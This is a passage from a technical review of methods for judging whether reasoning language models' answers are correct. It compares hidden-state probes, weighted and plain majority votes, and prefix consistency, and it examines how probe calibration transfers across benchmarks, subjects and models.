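| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 23.1 | 23.7 | 36.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 40.6 | 40.5 | 63.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.2 |

The probe was about half a point behind the vote on average for each model, and both were far below the oracle. The choice of layer made little difference. With Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 layers. The vote may even have been at a disadvantage because free-text answers are hard to match.

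The reason is the weak within-question ranking described earlier, with an AUROC of about 0.65.

Xi and colleagues therefore replaced the stated confidence in the model's own traces with the probe's score and trained the base model on the edited traces, so that users could get better confidence ratings without access to hidden states. The calibration error of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average over the other three sets. When they gave all traces on a question their average score, the error on those three sets fell further, to 0.099, even though the training labels no longer distinguished between traces on the same question.

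Weighting the vote by the retrained model's stated confidence could still help a little. With 16 traces per question on TriviaQA, the majority vote was right 78.6% of the time, the weighted vote 79.1%, and the most confident trace 77.8%.

### Why 280 weighted votes changed almost nothing

Althoubi tested weighted votes on a larger scale, using seven weights: the six signals in the combination described earlier and the combination itself. Testing each weight on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with a plain vote over eight traces. None showed a significant improvement after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study runs many tests. Only five had a p-value below 0.05 before the correction.

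The weighted vote and the plain majority vote disagree too rarely for weighting to make much difference. They agreed on 98.5% of 65,576 decisions. On the remaining 1,010 or so, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the other cases, the net gain from weighting is about 0.2 percentage points.

Part of this agreement follows from the choice of signals. One of the six is agreement between the traces, and weighting a vote by it can't change the winner, because the leading answer's traces already have the largest weights. Another is answer probability. In the combined score for Qwen3-8B, a high answer probability counted in favour of an answer with thinking off and against it with thinking on, so using it alone as a weight may favour the wrong traces.

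The low rate of disagreement also makes the significance tests weak. To reach significance after correction for 280 tests, a weighted vote would need to differ from the plain vote on at least 13 or 14 problems and be right every time. At a disagreement rate of 1.5%, the two votes differ on seven or eight problems in MATH-500 and on one or two in the AIME set. Althoubi acknowledges that the tests are conservative and relies more on the count of decisions. That count is good evidence that these weights make little difference over eight traces, but the tests could have missed a modest benefit on hard problems.

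### Why some weighted votes help

The number of traces probably explains part of the difference between these results and STEP's. With eight traces, the closest vote that isn't a tie is four to three, so the runner-up's average score has to be more than a third higher than the leader's to win the weighted vote. With 64 traces, a vote can be 30 to 29, and a difference of 4% is enough. The averages are also less noisy when each covers dozens of traces. But LiLaVe's advantage over a plain vote shrank on the reworded GSM8K problems as the number of samples rose.

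The training data may matter more. STEP and CLUE were trained on 64 and 32 attempts per problem, so their data could include both right and wrong traces for the same problem. Xi and colleagues trained their main probe on about one trace per question. Such a probe can do well in training by learning which questions are hard, without having to distinguish between two attempts at the same question. However, neither STEP nor CLUE balanced right and wrong traces within each problem, so their scores may also depend a good deal on problem difficulty. None of these studies trained the same probe on both kinds of data, which would settle the question.

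Althoubi tested weights but not filtering rules, which discard traces, so the null result doesn't cover CLUE's vote among the 16 closest traces. Filtering can overturn a clear majority by removing most of its votes.

Some benchmarks leave more room than others to improve on a plain majority vote. On MATH-500, a thinking model's plain vote is right on about 96% of the problems, while on HMMT 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's is right on 65%.

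Across the AIME results in the table above, CLUE's filtered vote gained nine problems in 180 attempts (three models with 60 problems each) and lost none overall. STEP's weights gained about five in 120 on AIME and HMMT 2025. These 300 attempts are not independent because the models share the same problems, but gains that repeat across models and both methods are unlikely to be luck alone. On this evidence, a vote that uses a probe trained on many attempts at similar problems is the best of the three rules for contest mathematics with dozens of traces. With eight traces, a plain vote does about as well and needs no training. The case for returning the single highest-scoring trace is weak in either setting.

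### Testing a trace by rewriting its ending

A user without access to hidden states can also weight the votes. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, delete the last quarter of each trace and have the model write a new ending. If the new answer matches the old one, that answer gets a full vote. If the answer changes, for example from 204 to 210, each of the two gets a smaller vote, one eighth in the strongest version. Because the new answers also count, the method can find a right answer that none of the original traces reached.

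This works because right answers are more likely than wrong ones to reappear after the rewriting. For GPT-OSS-120B, right answers reappeared 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3% on the olympiad-level science problems of FrontierScience. On AIME 2025, the rates were 95.5% and 61.7%. Right answers reappeared more often in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four benchmarks.

The effect on a vote is easiest to see with only two possible answers. Let π be the chance that a trace is right. When the two endings disagree, each answer gets the same small vote, so these cases cancel out. With many traces, the right answer wins if it collects more full votes than the wrong one:

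π · r_C > (1 − π) · r_W, or equivalently π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

A plain vote needs π above 50%. With the science figures for GPT-OSS-120B, the threshold falls to about 25%. This is only an illustration, because real problems have more than two possible answers and the two rates vary from problem to problem.

Iwase and colleagues also measured how well different signals rank traces on the same problem. The averages over the 20 combinations are:

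| Signal | Average within-problem AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Prefix consistency | 0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.57 |
| Token confidence near the end of the trace | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.53 |

Prefix consistency was the best signal in 15 of the 20 combinations. Stated confidence was close to guessing, so it helps little in choosing between traces, even where it predicts fairly well whether a single answer is correct. For Ministral3-14B, all three measures of token confidence scored below 0.43 on every benchmark, so the more confident trace was usually the wrong one.

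The better ranking saves tokens, even counting those in the new endings. To get 99% of the way from the accuracy of one trace to the best a plain vote could reach, the strongest version needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than the plain vote. For Ministral3-14B on AIME 2025, the plain vote used about 6.9 million tokens per problem, and prefix consistency used about a twentieth of that. These savings depend on the high target, because a plain vote needs very many traces to make the last small gains. On the FrontierScience problems, prefix consistency also cut GPT-OSS-120B's token use by a factor of about 20 at the 99% target, but only by about half at 90%.

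Prefix consistency doesn't help when a single trace is already nearly as accurate as a vote. For Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, a single trace was right 90.2% of the time and a vote over many traces 96.7%, and prefix consistency needed more tokens than plain voting. A rule that stops sampling once the vote looks settled used far fewer tokens there.

Prefix consistency needs neither labelled answers nor token probabilities but, like TrAC, it needs an interface that lets the model continue a given chain of thought. Iwase and colleagues did not compare it with a hidden-state probe. STEP's weights and prefix consistency both improve on a plain vote in contest mathematics, but only a test on the same traces could show which is better or whether they work well together.

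## Does a probe still work on new problems, subjects and models?

Majority voting works on a new model or subject without any training, as long as a program can tell which answers match. A correctness probe is trained on labelled traces from one model, usually on one kind of problem. Most probe results so far come from test problems that resemble the training problems, which is the easiest case. Someone with an unfamiliar kind of problem may have no answer key for training a probe, and would then have to use one trained on other problems.

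### Losing the ranking and losing the scale

On new problems, a probe can become worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, which lowers AUROC, or its scores can stop matching how often answers are correct, which raises the expected calibration error (ECE). Rescaling the scores can fix the calibration but not the ranking, so poor ranking normally requires training a new probe.

A change in difficulty can be enough to break the scale. Suppose that 75% of the training answers were right but only 20% of the answers to the new problems are. Suppose also that the hidden states of right answers look the same in both sets, and so do those of wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds are

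new odds = old odds × (new ratio of right to wrong) / (old ratio of right to wrong)

The ratio has fallen from 3 to 0.25, so the odds have to be divided by 12. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, should now be 0.43. This doesn't change the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same.

Harder problems don't always have this effect. If a hidden state that used to correspond to a 30% chance of being right still does, a harder set produces more low scores, but the scores remain accurate. A user can't tell which case applies without some labelled answers to the new problems.

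### From school problems to contests and logic puzzles

Zhang and colleagues trained probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on one set of problems and tested them on others. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the ECE.

| Training problems | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
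| Logic puzzles | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |
| AIME | – | – | 0.80 / 0.10 | – |

The probes lost almost no performance when transferred between GSM8K and MATH. The MATH probe still ranked AIME answers fairly well, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.28. The contrast was even clearer for the logic probe, which ranked AIME answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME but had the highest ECE in the table.

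Difficulty probably explains much of this. About 71% of the training answers on GSM8K and 77% on MATH were right, compared with about 12% of the test answers on AIME. When so few answers are right, scores that are too low can add at most 0.12 to the ECE, so more than half of each transferred probe's error must come from scores that are too high.

Poor transfer only partly explains the low AUROCs on the logic puzzles, since a probe trained on the puzzles reached just 0.67. The puzzles are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses may limit how well any probe can do. Still, on the puzzles the GSM8K probe lost most of its ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

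Results for the other five models are mostly similar. For the four other R1-Distill models, probes trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, or the reverse, had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.90. QwQ-32B was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.74 from GSM8K to MATH and only 0.55 from MATH to GSM8K. Across all six models, probes trained on GSM8K or MATH had an average ECE of 0.17 on AIME, compared with 0.11 for probes trained on AIME. The AIME test has at most 30 problems per model, so each model's AUROCs on it are imprecise. The reported changes in AUROC and ECE for the other five models are unreliable because their tables repeat the same baseline figures for every model.

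*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also found good transfer within mathematics. It tested a probe used to decide when a model should abstain, which transferred between GSM8K and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench in both directions with little loss. The paper measured accuracy among the answers kept at each abstention rate. That depends mainly on how the probe ranks answers, so the result doesn't show that the scale of its scores transferred.

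Transfer can also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far a probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. For a Llama probe, this margin fell from 18.9 points to 15.2 on new datasets, so it kept 81% of it. The Gemma and Qwen probes did worse on average than guessing the more common label. These are small models, but the results are a reason not to assume that a probe will transfer on one model just because a similar probe did on another.

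### Probe against stated confidence on harder problems

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared a probe with other confidence signals on problems of a different difficulty from those used to train it. The probe reads the hidden state just before the model writes its final answer. They trained it on 3,999 MATH problems and tested it without refitting on 580 attempts at 145 AIME and AMC problems.

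They ran the test on Qwen3-8B and on a version given further reinforcement learning, which trained the reasoning and the stated confidence separately to improve both accuracy and calibration. They compared the probe with token probabilities and, for the second version, stated confidence. They also recalibrated both alternatives by isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never reverses the order of two scores. The table compares the probe with the best alternative on each measure.

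| | Probe AUROC | Best other AUROC | Probe ECE | Best other ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B with confidence training | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

Token probability was the best alternative for ranking in both cases, and the probe's lead over it is statistically clear. For calibration, the best alternative was recalibrated token probability for the first model and recalibrated stated confidence for the second. The first model wasn't prompted to state its confidence, so the large ECE difference in the top row doesn't show that the probe is better calibrated than stated confidence.

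Recalibrated stated confidence can also have a lower ECE than the probe on MATH-500, which resembles the training problems. For the model with confidence training, it kept that advantage on the harder contests, while the probe was better at ranking. The size of the advantage is unclear because the paper gives a difference of 0.040, with a 95% interval of 0.009 to 0.074, but the two ECEs in its table differ by only 0.018. The paper also doesn't report results for a recalibrated probe, which might have had an ECE as low.

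Probes trained on random labels or shuffled activations performed close to chance, so the real probe uses information in the hidden states. But thinking was off in both models, and responses were limited to 3,000 tokens. Unfinished responses could have raised the probe's AUROC, as they could have in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The test may therefore be weak evidence of how well probes work on traces of 15,000 tokens.

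Stated confidence can also become less well calibrated on new data. In the same paper's forecasting experiments, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence rose from 0.093 to 0.178 on questions from another news source, while the probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140.

### From trivia to mathematics

Xi and colleagues tested a larger change, from trivia questions to MATH-500. Their probe ranked the mathematics answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but had an ECE of 0.398. Since 94% of the answers were right, scores that were too high can account for at most 0.06 of that error, so the probe's average score must have been between 0.55 and 0.66, far below the model's accuracy.

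A change in accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because the same probe stayed calibrated on other trivia sets with very different accuracies:

| Test set | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Probe ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (training source) | 73% | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.075 |
| MATH-500 | 94% | 0.398 |

The scale carried over to EntityQuestions, where accuracy fell by 46 points, but not to MATH-500, where accuracy rose by 21 points. The change of subject, or the longer reasoning that comes with it, seems to have mattered more than the change in accuracy.

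Xi and colleagues also tested the model they had trained to state the probe's scores as its own confidence. Although that training used only trivia, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.872 and an ECE of 0.053 on MATH-500. The same training without the probe's scores gave 0.718 and 0.081. So the retrained model kept the probe's ranking ability without its scale problem, though a low ECE is easier to achieve when 90% of the answers are right.

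Other studies found weaker transfer between factual questions and mathematics. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes transferred reasonably well within a domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently between domains. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), probes that read only the question and were trained on factual questions performed close to chance on GSM8K, no matter how many labelled examples they had. Xi and colleagues' probe reads the hidden state after the chain of thought, which may be why its ranking transferred better.

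Arithmetic also stood out in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which tested transfer among 25 reasoning tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROCs were 0.62 to 0.75 for transfer among logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks, but only 0.55 to 0.63 for transfer to or from arithmetic. These probes distinguish recovering states from failed ones in a chain of thought, which isn't quite the same as judging an answer, and the models tested aren't reasoning models.

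### Between mathematics and science

There is little direct evidence on whether a probe trained on mathematics can judge science answers. STEP's vote weights and an early-stopping probe, both trained on mathematics, helped somewhat on GPQA-Diamond, but those results don't show how well such a probe would judge a single science answer. Althoubi's combination of six signals, fitted on MATH-500, was no better on average than vote share on the other benchmarks. The closest evidence on transfer in the other direction is Xi and colleagues' trivia probe.

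Retraining on the new subject helps, but the results are modest. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Trace*, fitted a hidden-state score on GPQA and used it to pick one of 64 traces for each unseen question. Accuracy averaged 68.1% over five combinations of model and reasoning mode, compared with 63.5% for a random trace. They give no majority-vote result for this test. Liang and colleagues rebuilt CLUE from 5,000 questions in subjects including physics, law and finance. It then classified about 60% of answers correctly, better than GPT-4o judging without the reference answers, but too low for a user to rely on.

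Xi and colleagues' probe transferred better between two sets of multiple-choice knowledge questions. It was trained on MMLU, where it had an AUROC of 0.857 and an ECE of 0.030. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of four, it had an AUROC of 0.828 and an ECE of 0.089. Stated confidence was worse on both sets.

In that experiment, Xi and colleagues presented each MMLU question with its options in four orders. When Qwen3-14B's majority answer was the same wrong option in every order, the probe's average score was still 0.67. Voting shares this weakness, because it would also assign high confidence to those wrong answers.

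### Choosing among traces from a new competition

Chen and colleagues also tested whether scores trained on one mathematics competition help choose among traces from another. They used *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They summarised the hidden states of a trace in 64 numbers, each tied to a group of related words, such as words about caution. They then estimated these numbers from how heavily the trace used each expert. Recording expert use adds almost no time, whereas reading the hidden states in their set-up required a second pass over the trace.

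A classifier was trained on one of four competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BRUMO 2025) and applied unchanged to the other three. The figures for the two gpt-oss models are averages over three levels of reasoning effort.

| Accuracy (%) with 64 traces | Random trace | Top hidden-state score | Majority vote | Hidden-state weights | Routing weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
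| gpt-oss-20b | 57.5 | 62.5 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.4 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 78.8 | 85.3 | 90.8 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct | 60.9 | 65.6 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 73.1 |

On new competitions, the top-scoring trace was right more often than a random one, so the scores still carried some information about individual traces. But it was 5 to 9 points less accurate than the majority vote. Weighting the vote by expert routing beat the plain vote in seven of the eight combinations of model and reasoning mode. Weighting it by hidden states was better in four, worse in three and tied in one.

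The gains from routing are 0.3 to 2.3 points on average. The four competitions have 120 problems in total, so one point is about one problem. Chen and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the voting gains. They built the 64 numbers partly from unlabelled traces on 24 of the test problems, but removing those problems didn't reduce the hidden-state score's average advantage over a random trace.

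In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed both the model and the problems. Their *sparse autoencoder* uses a language model with half a billion parameters to turn each written step into a vector with few active entries. A small classifier predicts from this vector whether the step is correct, and its predictions serve as weights in a vote.

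When Yang and colleagues used their method to weight 16 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, a gain of one problem. Accuracy didn't change on AIME 2025 (66.7%) or MATH-500 (95.6%). For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the weighted vote got three more problems right on MATH-500 and no more on either AIME set. Yang and colleagues suggest that the small model lacks the capacity to judge the harder reasoning. Their method can score another model's traces because it reads the written text, so it is closer to a small separate verifier than to a probe on the model's own hidden states.

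### Moving to another model

Changing models normally means training a new probe. Hidden states can differ in length between models, and even when the lengths match, the same position in the vector may not mean the same thing. The best layer can also change. Sarfati and colleagues selected layer 18 for Qwen3-8B and layer 21 for the version with confidence training. Even within the same Ministral model, Xi and colleagues had to move one probe from layer 20 to layer 24 after raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5.

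Some probes may still work on other models in the same family. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* reports that a Gnosis probe trained on a small model transfers to larger versions without retraining.

For mathematics, a probe may not need the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), probes on a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's in predicting whether the first model would answer mathematics problems correctly, though they did have an advantage on factual questions. The paper's explanation is that other models can also detect how difficult a mathematics problem is. A user without access to a commercial model's hidden states might therefore use a probe on an open model to estimate the commercial model's chance of solving a mathematics problem, but not to choose among its traces.

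### How many labels a probe needs

The methods differ widely in how much labelled data they used:

| Method | Labelled data |
| --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | up to 1,000 problems per set, giving about 4,200 to 9,000 labelled answers |
| Sarfati and colleagues, mathematics | 3,999 problems |
| Xi and colleagues, trivia | 10,000 questions |
| Chen and colleagues, competitions | 30 problems with up to 64 traces each |
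| Liang and colleagues, CLUE on mixed subjects | 5,000 questions |

The researchers used these amounts, but a probe may need less. Srey and colleagues got most of the performance with 128 to 256 labelled answers to short questions.

Some methods need a second labelled set to choose a threshold. *Thought calibration* (2025), a method for stopping a trace early, used 500 mathematics and science questions for training and 450 for calibration. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) used 3,000 problems for training and 1,000 for calibration. Its evaluation leaves out problems that the model never solves, so it doesn't test whether the method can detect a hopeless attempt.

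Generating the training traces also takes computation. Judging an answer from one trace instead of an eight-trace vote saves seven traces per problem. If all traces are about the same length, the savings offset the generation of 1,000 training traces after about 143 problems and 10,000 after about 1,430, not counting the work of obtaining an answer key.

### What to recheck after a change

After changing the model, a user has to generate and label new traces, select the layer again and retrain the probe. A new prompt, sampling temperature or token limit may not require retraining, but it is a reason to measure AUROC and ECE again.

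If only the subject has changed, the user can run the old probe on a labelled sample from the new subject. If the AUROC is about as high as on the old subject, refitting the scale may be enough. Otherwise, the probe needs new training data. If the probe will be used to choose among traces, the sample also needs several traces per problem so that the user can measure the within-problem AUROC.

The sample has to contain enough wrong answers. A model that is right 94% of the time makes only about 12 errors in 200 answers, so collecting 50 errors takes more than 800 answers.

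Voting and stated confidence also need some checking. For a vote, the user should test whether the program still matches equivalent answers and how often answers with high agreement are right. With stated confidence, the program may fail to read the ratings even if they are still well calibrated. Most of the unreadable ratings in Xi and colleagues' MATH-500 test were numbers the model had written in a different format.
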